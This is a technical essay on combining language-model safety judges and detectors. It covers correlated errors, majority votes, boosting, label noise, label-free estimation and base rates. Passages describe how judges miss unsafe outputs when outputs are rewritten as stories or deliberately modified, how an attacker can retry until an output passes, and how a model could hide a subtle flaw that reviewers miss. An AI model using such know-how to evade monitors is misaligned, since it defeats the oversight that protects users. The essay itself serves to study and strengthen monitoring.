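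The statements concerned general facts, reading comprehension and film reviews, not safety. But a judge aimed at the pool's blind spot had an edge there, though the edge was much smaller away from its training data. A different kind of probe, trained only to recognise truth, did better at the same ranking, scoring 90%. So some of the apparent common blind spot came from poor use of the activations, which a better judge could fix.

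### Majority voting with correlated judges

The usual argument for a panel of judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more often than not, their majority becomes more reliable as their number grows. The majority of nine independent judges, each with 60% accuracy, is right about 73% of the time, and with enough such judges the majority would almost never be wrong.

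Language models do not make independent mistakes. The usual measure is the error correlation ρ between two judges, which is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always err together. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as it would for

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.4, nine judges are worth about 2.1, and no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.4, or 2.5.

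This effective number measures variance, so it does not determine how accurate a vote is. Suppose the nine judges share a single verdict on a random 40% of outputs and judge the rest independently. Their correlation is then 0.4 and their effective number is only about two, yet their majority is right 68% of the time, well above the accuracy of any one judge. By contrast, no two of the original judges A, B and C err on the same output, which gives a correlation of −3/7 and an effective number of 21.

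Two pools can also agree in every pairwise statistic and still perform very differently. Each pool below has three judges and ten outputs.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 70% | 70% |
| Outputs that any given pair both get wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Error correlation of each pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Outputs that all three get wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs that exactly two get wrong | 3 | 0 |
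| Outputs that exactly one gets wrong | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 70% | 90% |

In pool 2, all the judges are wrong on the same output, but only one judge makes each of the other mistakes, so the majority corrects them. In pool 1, at least one judge is right on each output, yet no weighted vote is right on more than seven of the ten. If the three outputs with two mistakes and one output with none each get a weight of 1/4, every judge is right on exactly half of the total weight, so no weighted vote can be right on all ten outputs.

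*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general version of this point. If all the models in a pool are wrong together on a share β of questions, no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. With three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine β. Pool 1 shows that even a β of zero does not guarantee that a good vote exists.

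AdaBoost does not require the judges to be independent, but other judges in the vote must be able to outweigh each mistake without making the vote wrong on other outputs.

### How far language models' mistakes overlap

Much of the evidence comes from models answering questions, because benchmarks publish many of these answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM. Random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13% and 33%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of accurate models.

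This result matters most for judges that name a hazard category. With only two labels, two judges that are wrong about the same output always give the same answer, so the important question is how often they are wrong together, which these percentages do not measure.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that covers both. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

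Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to grade other models' free-text answers without a reference solution. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B scored a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. This suggests that a safety judge could be especially lenient towards a model with similar blind spots, but the researchers tested only knowledge questions.

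*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a panel of judges directly, testing nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%.

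All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. By Chen's argument, no vote could have exceeded 94.9%. The majority vote reached only 72%, so at least one judge was right on most of the pairs it got wrong. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could do much better. The data don't quite establish this, because the study did not try boosted weights, but pool 1 above shows how it could be true.

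Making the judges reason step by step increased their correlation to 0.46. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on tasks of this kind, so language models seem to be more correlated with one another than people are.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for checking data about products in online shops. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but its vote beat every member.

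The evidence closest to safety grading comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They gave several pools of judges 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer models, and asked which response in each pair the dataset labels as preferred.

| Pool | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
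|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet their mistakes overlap the most, and their majority vote is less accurate than they are on average. With 300 pairs, each majority figure is uncertain by about five percentage points, so the last column isn't a reliable ranking of the pools. The differences in correlation are much clearer. On a general preference benchmark, the average correlation between a frontier model and a small one was only 0.07. Adding weak judges to strong ones may therefore help more than adding more strong ones, although on that benchmark the three leading models alone had the most accurate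 majority, at 93.3%.

Hossain and colleagues found signs that better weighting could help. Their main pool had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The majority vote was wrong on 319 pairs from the general benchmark, and removing one cluster of judges with similar errors corrected 104 of them. Removing the cluster could also have made some correct verdicts wrong, which this count leaves out. Still, the corrections mean that the right answer often had substantial support but was outvoted by the cluster.

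Using models from different families is a common way to seek variety, but it helps only modestly. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The gap was larger in *SynthAVE*, where the correlations were 0.53 and 0.34. Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

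The reason is that shared mistakes depend on accuracy as well as correlation. For two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂, the share of outputs that both get wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1−e₁)·e₂(1−e₂)).

If two judges each err on 20% of outputs, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2% of outputs. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving both error rates reduces them to 4.2%. The same arithmetic explains a result from Gorbett and colleagues, who compared probes with text verdicts from the same models. Two probes both accepted 9.1% of false statements, compared with 13.3% for the text verdicts. The probes' errors were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25), so almost all the improvement came from their higher accuracy.

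Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model in a pool fails at once. Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small count, and these models were solving problems rather than judging outputs. But a developer who uses pairwise correlations to estimate how often all the judges fail together could underestimate it by a factor of two.

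### Repeated checks by the same judge

A cheaper way to build a panel is to ask one model the same question several times. The verdicts can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested this with six identical checkers per response. If too few approved, the system discarded the response and generated another.

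In one task, a user pressed GPT-4o mini to accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and it did so 62 times out of 100. With the checkers in place, 15.6% of the approved responses were wrong. In the other task, a customer-service bot revealed a password in 11 of 50 responses to an attack, and the checkers reduced the rate to 3.2%.

Repeating a check averages out the randomness in a single verdict, but it can't change the rate at which the checker approves a given response. If the checker approves a particular unsafe response 90% of the time, about 90 of every hundred checks will wrongly approve it. Watts and Sokol prove that failures fall exponentially as compute increases, but only if some safe response has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one.

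That condition is easier for their system to meet than for a detector, because their system can discard even good responses until it finds one that the checkers approve. A detector has to label every output it is given, so repeated checks work only if every safe output has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one.

Differences between unsafe responses also affect cost. When Watts and Sokol treated all bad responses to the mathematics problem as equally likely to win approval, they estimated that achieving a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 50 times as much as using no checkers. The estimate rose to 109 times when they used a separate approval rate for each response. For the password task, the same change raised the estimate from 41 times to 160. Both figures extrapolate from at most 100 sampled responses, so a single deceptive response missing from the sample could invalidate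 them.

### Finding where the edge disappears

A developer can test the premise with labelled outputs that weren't used to train the judges. The simplest test doesn't require boosting. Seven judges with two labels can produce at most 2⁷, or 128, patterns of verdicts. The developer groups the outputs by pattern, counts the less common label in each group, and adds up the counts. The total is the smallest number of mistakes that any rule based on the verdicts could make on those outputs. If it is too high, better weights won't help, and the pool needs scores or new judges.

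Boosting then shows how close a weighted vote can get, and which outputs stand in the way. The developer splits the labelled outputs into two halves and proceeds as follows:

1. Run AdaBoost on one half, choosing the judge with the largest edge in each round and allowing opposites.
2. Before adding each judge to the vote, give every output in the other half the weight that AdaBoost would, proportional to exp(−y·f(x)), where f is the vote so far.
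3. Measure the chosen judge's edge on the second half under those weights, and record it along with the error of the vote.
4. Stop when the edge is no longer clearly above zero, and save the outputs with the most weight.

The second half is necessary because the judge that does best on the first half may do so partly by luck. With weights wᵢ that sum to one, the standard error of an edge is at most about ½√(Σwᵢ²). If the weight is spread evenly over 400 outputs, this is 0.025, so an edge of 0.05 is just distinguishable from zero. If most of the weight has moved to 25 outputs, the standard error is about 0.1, and the developer needs more labels before drawing a conclusion.

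A pool can't keep a useful edge on the first half while its error there stays high. By the exponential bound on AdaBoost's training error, if the vote's error never falls below 5%, the squared edges can add up to no more than ln(20)/2, or about 1.5, so at most 599 rounds can have an edge of 0.05 or more. For a fixed pool, a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, can also find the exact reweighting on which the pool's best edge is smallest. If a developer will accept some mistakes, the program also caps each weight at 1/(δn).

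The heaviest outputs approximate the pool's hard-core set. They should include both the outputs that the judges miss and the similar-looking ones that they get right. The developer can look for a feature these outputs share, such as a language, a topic or a style of attack, and collect fresh outputs of the same kind to train and test a new judge. The test set must give both sorts of output equal weight, because a judge that flags everything would catch every missed unsafe output and still have no edge. If the new judge is right on 58% of 600 such outputs, its edge is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02, and boosting can continue.

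## Labels, label errors and outputs unlike the training set

AdaBoost needs a reference label for every output it trains on, because it reweights the outputs according to where each judge disagrees with the labels. It also uses the labels to set each judge's weight in the final vote. Once trained, the detector can classify new outputs without labels.

This is a problem for oversight because developers use judges when there are too few people to label the outputs, or when people can't tell which outputs are unsafe.

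### Where the labels come from

If experts can recognise unsafe outputs but work slowly, a developer can pay for a few thousand labels and leave the remaining outputs to the judges. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 model answers and hired outside labellers, who first had to pass a quiz of ten examples, for another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

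The labellers rated whether a model had complied with a harmful request, not whether its instructions would work. Malicious code that would not run could therefore count as harmful. Labellers without specialist knowledge can apply this definition, but a detector boosted on their labels learns to recognise compliance, which is only a rough guide to danger.

Label errors are a harder problem when nobody can recognise them. If a model hides a subtle flaw in a long program and the reviewer misses it, the reviewer will label the program "safe", and a vote that agrees with every label will pass it. Raman and Tewari (2022), in *Online Agnostic Multiclass Boosting*, call error-free labelling a very strong assumption because it "requires the existence of an expert that perfectly labels the data". Some researchers instead train on cases that people can label easily and hope that the result carries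 over to harder ones.

A developer could also take labels from a stronger model. Boosting would then produce a detector that imitates that model, including its mistakes, but needs less computation. Such imitations can be useful. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate their combination of 33 judges, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy with less than a thousandth of the computation. But the imitation gives no new information about whether the original was right.

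### What one wrong label does to the weights

A labelling error rate of 5% is large when only about 5% of outputs are unsafe, as is often the case. Among the 10,000 outputs used earlier to illustrate error rates, 479 were unsafe. If labellers got a random 5% of these outputs wrong, they would mark about 476 safe outputs as unsafe and 24 unsafe outputs as safe. Just over half of the outputs labelled unsafe would then be safe.

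AdaBoost concentrates on label errors. If a labeller mislabels output 10 in the earlier ten-output example, judges A, B and C each appear to have made a fourth mistake, because all three are right about that output. Over the first three rounds, its weight rises from 1/10 to 1/8, 1/6 and then 5/22. If the rounds continue, the weight approaches 1/4, where no judge has an edge. The vote after three rounds is still right about all ten outputs, though, including the mislabelled one, because no judge in the pool reproduces the labeller's error.

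We now add a weaker judge, D, that is wrong on outputs 1, 4, 7 and 10. With correct labels, AdaBoost does not pick D in the first three rounds, and the vote gets every output right. With output 10 mislabelled, D appears to be 70% accurate and the others 60%, so AdaBoost picks D first. As the rounds continue, D's total vote approaches 0.69 and the others approach 0.45 each. D and A then wrongly outvote B and C on output 1, and D and one other judge do the same to the remaining two on outputs 4 and 7. The one wrong label therefore cuts the vote's true accuracy from 100% to 70%. The vote is still right about output 10, so it disagrees with the wrong label.

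The same problem occurs in larger sets. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each apparent mistake by 1/(2ε), which is 1.25 when the chosen judge has an edge of 0.1. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the chosen judges are right about all of those outputs. By round 11, the mislabelled outputs would hold about 47% of the weight, but a judge with an edge of 0.1 can get only 40% wrong. AdaBoost could then keep that edge only by finding judges that repeat some of the labelling errors, and the earlier guarantee for 1,000 outputs needed an edge of 0.1 for 346 rounds.

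### Why random noise defeats convex boosters

In 2008, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that other boosting algorithms share this weakness with AdaBoost. Many boosters choose votes that minimise the average of φ(y·f(x)) over the labelled outputs, where φ is a potential function. AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e^−z. The theorem covers every convex potential, including AdaBoost's and the logistic loss. A convex potential is roughly a smooth curve that bends upwards and falls towards zero as z grows.

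In the theorem, each label has the same probability η of being flipped, independently of the others, and η can be any number between 0 and 1/2. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the result that, for any such η and any convex potential, there is a set of examples on which minimising the potential with noisy labels fails to achieve nontrivial accuracy. Without noise, a weighted vote could classify the same examples perfectly. Collecting more noisy labels would not help, because the failure occurs even when the booster has the whole noisy distribution.

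In the four-judge example, output 10 is easy because A, B and C all get it right. Once it has the wrong label, their agreement looks like a confident mistake, which a convex potential penalises heavily. Minimising the total penalty then means relying less on these good judges and more on D. Logistic regression without a constant term also gets outputs 1, 4 and 7 wrong, even though its weights level off.

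The theorem shows only that a bad dataset exists for each potential and noise rate, and it applies to classifiers that take a weighted sum. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) collects statements about the theorem from later papers, including one that goes further and calls every method with a convex loss "inherently ill-suited to random label noise".

A developer with a small fixed pool of judges can avoid the weighted sum by grouping outputs by their pattern of verdicts, as in the earlier test of a pool, and choosing the more common label for each pattern. Random label flips at a rate below 1/2 don't change which label is more common, given enough examples of the pattern. This method is impractical for a large pool because most patterns would have few or no labelled examples.

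### Boosters that tolerate noise

Another response is to use a non-convex potential, as Freund's BrownBoost does. BrownBoost eventually puts little weight on outputs that the vote keeps getting badly wrong. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) presents experiments that support Freund's claim that BrownBoost can withstand random noise, and gives a heuristic for setting its parameters. But BrownBoost can't always distinguish a mislabelled output from a correctly labelled but unusual one, so when it is used to train a safety detector, it may put little weight on a rare kind of attack as well as on the labelling errors.

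Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about how the labels arose, so it can't guarantee an error near zero. As *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) explains, the goal is an error close to that of the best classifier in a chosen reference class, such as all weighted votes of a pool of judges.

*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* describes a guarantee of this kind by Kalai, Mansour and Verbin. Suppose that whenever some reference classifier has an edge of at least α, the weak learner finds a classifier with an edge of at least γ, which may be much smaller. Their algorithm then produces a classifier with

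error ≤ Δ + α + τ,

where Δ is the lowest error in the reference class and τ is as small as one likes. If the best reference classifier disagrees with 8% of the labels and α is 0.05, the guarantee is an error of about 13%.

Some agnostic boosters change the labels instead of the weights. Raman and Tewari's algorithm gives every weak learner each output once, with a label drawn at random. The next learner is more likely to receive the recorded label the more often earlier learners get the output wrong. A mislabelled output therefore cannot count for more than one output, whereas AdaBoost can give it a quarter of the total weight, as in the ten-output example.

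This protection can require many learners. If each of N learners achieves at least a fraction c of the best reference classifier's edge, up to a small slack, one term in the bound on the final shortfall is of order 1/(c√N). When c is 0.1, reducing that term to 0.05 takes about 40,000 learners, ignoring constants. The number of labels required is better understood. According to *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026), da Cunha and colleagues gave upper and lower bounds on it in 2025 that match up to logarithmic factors.

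An agnostic guarantee can be more useful than it looks when the errors are random. If labellers flip each label with probability η, then for any fixed classifier

error against the noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

With η at 5%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 5% of the labels, and one that disagrees with 6% has a true error of only about 1.1%. The label errors also leave the ranking of classifiers unchanged, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels also best fits the true ones.

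This relationship fails when the errors are systematic. If every reviewer overlooks the same kind of hidden flaw, a classifier that detects it will agree less with the labels than one that misses it. An agnostic booster would choose the one that misses the flaw, and its guarantee would still hold.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If labels are too expensive, a developer can try to estimate the judges' accuracy from how often they agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. In their model, each output has an unknown true label, each judge has its own error rates, and the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. The method starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority verdict. It uses these labels to estimate each judge's error rates, uses those rates to update the probability of each label, and repeats the two steps until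 the estimates settle.

Three judges are enough to see why this can work. Assume that each judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs, and let aᵢⱼ be how often judges i and j agree minus how often they disagree. If their errors are independent, then

aᵢⱼ = (2γᵢ)(2γⱼ), and so (2γ₁)² = a₁₂·a₁₃ / a₂₃.

Suppose that judges 1 and 2 agree on 62% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 56%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The three differences are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The formula, which requires no labels, gives 2γ₁ = 0.6, so judge 1 is 80% accurate. The same calculation gives 70% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3.

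The formula gives the same result for three good judges as for three that are wrong as often as the good ones are right, because reversing every verdict leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. The usual solution is to assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose three judges are each 60% accurate, judges 1 and 2 always give the same verdict, and judge 3 makes independent mistakes. Then a₁₂ is 1 and the other two differences are 0.04, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for judges 1 and 2 and 52% for judge 3. The duplication raises the estimates for judges 1 and 2 and lowers the estimate for the only judge that could correct them. AdaBoost handles duplicates well, but it needs labels to do so.

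Saad-Falcon and colleagues adapted the label-free approach to language models in a system called Weaver. The broader technique is known as weak supervision. Weaver converts each judge's scores into verdicts on whether an answer is correct, and then finds error rates that fit the observed overlaps. For two judges, the share of answers that both approve should be

b·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − b)·fᵢ·fⱼ,

where b is the share of answers that are correct, and t and f are the rates at which a judge approves correct and incorrect answers. Weaver matches such equations for every pair of judges at once.

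Weaver picked one answer out of 100 generated by Llama 3.3 70B. Its choice was correct 87.7% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The most common answer was correct 72.2% of the time, and a perfect selector would have achieved 91.9%.

Weaver still needed labels, typically for 5 to 10 questions per benchmark, to estimate b and set the judges' thresholds. In one comparison, average accuracy was 79.0% with a default threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with thresholds set on 1% of the data, and 87.5% with thresholds set on 5%. In another test, removing judges that approved nearly everything or nearly nothing raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

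These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Picking one good answer from 100 is easier than labelling every answer correctly. The judges' scores also had an average correlation of only about 0.03, which suggests that these judges overlapped far less than those in the panels described earlier, although correlation between scores isn't the same as correlation between errors.

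Kohli tested Dawid and Skene's model on one of those panels, which had nine language models judging four datasets. The method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Agreement was also weaker evidence than under the model's assumptions. When all nine judges agreed on the sentence pairs described earlier, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges of the same quality.

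Adding judges does not necessarily fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a rule which assumes independence can keep a constant error rate as the number of judges grows, even if every judge beats chance. In one pool of the kind the theorem describes, about 30% of the judges flag any given safe output. For four out of five unsafe outputs, about 90% of the judges flag the output, but for the rest, a shared blind spot leaves only about 10% flagging it. Each judge catches 74% of unsafe outputs overall. A rule that assumes independence treats a 10% flag rate as strong evidence of safety, so it misses a fifth of the unsafe outputs no matter how many judges vote.

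In this artificial case, 10% is suspiciously low even for a safe output, so a rule that models the dependence can get nearly everything right. The researchers also fitted such rules to real data without using labels. Six language models judged whether online comments were toxic. An equal vote was right on 69% of the comments, a weighted vote that assumed independence on 72%, and the most flexible model of the dependence on 79%. The sample included as many contested comments as clear ones, so accuracy would probably be higher on everyday comments.

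Even a good model of dependence can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share if their verdicts on the outputs they get wrong look the same as on outputs they get right. *AGORA* (2026), which also combines judges without labels, similarly warns that its results inherit any bias common to all the judges.

A developer also can't solve the problem by boosting the judges on labels estimated from their own verdicts. Under Dawid and Skene's model with two labels, the estimated label is a weighted vote of the judges plus a constant. If the pool also contains a judge that labels every output "safe", that judge can supply the constant, so some weighted vote matches every estimated label. Boosting would find such a vote and reach zero training error, no matter how wrong the estimated labels were.

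### When new outputs differ from the labelled ones

The guarantees so far cover new outputs only if they come from the same source as the labelled ones. However, a vote that is right on every kind of output in the labelled set stays right if those kinds become more or less common. If the vote makes mistakes, its error grows by at most a factor of r when no kind of output becomes more than r times as common, so an error of 1% could become 10% when r is 10. There is no such limit on the error for kinds of output that were missing from the labelled set.

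The four judges that did little better than a coin flip in *A Coin Flip for Safety* graded answers from models under attack. The paper used 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and several attack methods. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful, but the human labellers agreed about only 1,437 of them.

For one comparison, the researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack, 2,746 in total. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, ranked a harmful answer from the Llama model above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

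The balanced set also happens to test boosting. StrongREJECT flagged every answer in it and so was right on half. Schapire reweighted data in the same way for his second classifier in 1990, and the other judges needed an edge on this set to be useful. The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another, so the edge was small. Further reweighting would probably have made it smaller. One of the four judges was right on only 17% of the answers that the other three all got wrong.

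The researchers also tested an ensemble that averaged the judges' scores, but the average did not correlate clearly with the human ratings. For several of the harmful requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The researchers concluded that ensembles are not enough to fix these failures. They did not try fitted weights, which might have done somewhat better, but boosting can gain little from four judges with small edges and shared mistakes.

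Attackers can also make the shift worse by selecting for a judge's mistakes. Some attacks generate many answers and keep one that a judge flags as harmful, which tends to collect false alarms. In one comparison, the attack that the judge rated most successful was the least successful after researchers corrected for this. Against a deployed detector, someone who can retry until an output passes would instead collect the unsafe outputs that the detector misses.

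A change of writing style alone can affect a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 outputs, half of them unsafe. They had another model rewrite the outputs in different styles, and new human labels agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. They also tried three modifications that were meant to mislead the judge but left any harmful content in place. The table gives the share of unsafe outputs that each judge missed.

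| Judge | Original outputs | Rewritten as stories | Worst of three deliberate modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With 50 unsafe outputs, one output is two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large differences show how misleading fitted weights can be. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original outputs, at 93%, so the log-odds rule would give it the largest weight, 2.59. The HarmBench classifier, at 83%, would get 1.59. But under the deliberate modifications, WildGuard did worst of the four judges and the HarmBench classifier did best.

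A weighted vote would still have done much better than WildGuard alone. One modification made WildGuard miss every unsafe output, while Llama Guard 3 missed 28% and the HarmBench classifier 12%. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier have log-odds weights of 2.44 and 1.59, so they can outvote WildGuard and ShieldGemma when they agree. The vote would therefore have missed between 28% and 40% of the unsafe outputs. Llama Guard 3 alone would have done at least as well, but a developer who had only the original outputs would not have known to prefer it.

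The systems that judges oversee are also changing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Boosting robustness

Boosting theory can be extended to cover deliberate modifications. Suppose an adversary can replace an output x with any member of a known set of altered versions, U(x). A classifier is robustly right on x if it labels every version correctly. If a learner can always produce a classifier that is robustly right on more than half of the weight, ordinary boosting applies with "robustly right" in place of "right".

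Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, showed that a much smaller share can be enough. Their learner produces classifiers that are accurate on ordinary examples but give stable verdicts on only a small fraction β of them, perhaps 10%. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the current examples.
2. Let it answer only when every original that could have produced the altered version in question would get the same label from it. Otherwise it abstains.
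3. Collect examples for which every classifier so far abstains on at least one altered version (not necessarily the same version for each classifier), and train the next classifier on those.
4. To classify something new, use the answer of the first classifier in the sequence that does not abstain.

Each round covers at least a fraction β of the remaining examples. The algorithm needs ln(2/τ)/β rounds to reduce the robust error to a target τ, or about 53 rounds when β is 10% and τ is 1%.

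On the fraction β of examples, a barely robust learner's verdict must stay the same across every original that shares an altered version with x, which is a larger set than U(x). If U(x) contains everything within some distance of x, the larger set extends twice as far. Blum and colleagues proved that this stricter requirement is necessary. They also gave a case where a learner is robust to U(x) on half of the examples, but no algorithm can achieve a robust error below 1/2.

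The theorem also assumes that no permitted alteration changes the true label. For language models, a rewrite that preserves meaning satisfies this assumption, but an unrestricted edit can turn a harmful answer into a harmless one. The developer would need to describe the permitted rewrites precisely enough to check every original that could have produced a given text. That is feasible for small changes to an image's pixel values, but nobody can list all the texts that might have been rewritten as a particular story.

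Finally, the classifiers must already be very accurate on unaltered examples. In the basic version, their error on these examples can be at most βτ/2, which is 0.05% in the example above. A second version adds a layer of ordinary boosting and raises the limit to β/6, or about 1.7%. The best judge tested by Eiras and colleagues had an error of 7% on unaltered outputs.

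## Rare unsafe outputs and unequal error costs

A boosted vote with a very low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms if unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is unsafe, and that a detector catches 99% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In a million outputs, it catches 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

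This detector's overall error is 1%. A detector that never flags anything, like the sham judge described earlier, has an error of only 0.01%.

### What an alarm is worth

The share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate, r is the share of unsafe outputs that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 99% of unsafe outputs.

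| Base rate | Precision if f is 1% | Precision if f is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. On test data with a base rate of 4.8%, 30% of the alarms from the 400-million-parameter classifier described earlier were correct. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one alarm in 1,150 would be correct.

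Benchmark results often don't show this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scores a hijacked agent above a normal one 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, would be only 7.6% if 2% of runs were attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% were. Precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the test. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only difficult ones.

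F1 can be just as misleading. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), two guards had F1 scores of 88.8% and 88.5% on harmful requests. With each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, one caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and the other 46.6%. On responses, the best guard caught 93.2% of the unsafe ones at the same limit. But 5% is a loose limit for rare harms. If 1 in 10,000 responses were unsafe, that guard could raise over 500 false alarms for every unsafe response it caught.

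Combining detectors can reduce precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble for spotting AI-generated images with a single detector. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, so if 1% of images were AI-generated, its precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

A developer can sometimes raise the base rate instead. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. It also recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, because the true rate is rarely known.

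AdaBoost can learn even when unsafe outputs are rare. If its pool includes a judge that always answers "safe", AdaBoost may pick that judge first, but it then gives half of the total weight to the unsafe outputs. With an edge of 0.1 in every round, the earlier bound on training error reaches 1 in a million after 691 rounds. At that level, the vote would miss at most 1% of the unsafe outputs, and about 99% of its alarms would be right. Finding enough unsafe outputs to train on is much harder.

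### Moving the threshold

AdaBoost flags an output when its score f(x) is above zero, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose instead that a false alarm costs c_FP and a miss costs c_FN. If an output is unsafe with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP and passing it has an expected cost of p·c_FN. As Nikolaou, Edakunni and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-sensitive boosting algorithms*, explain, the developer should therefore flag it when

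p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any output with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. A precision of 1% can then be reasonable, for instance if each alarm only sends the output to a second judge. It would be much less acceptable if each alarm blocked a user's answer.

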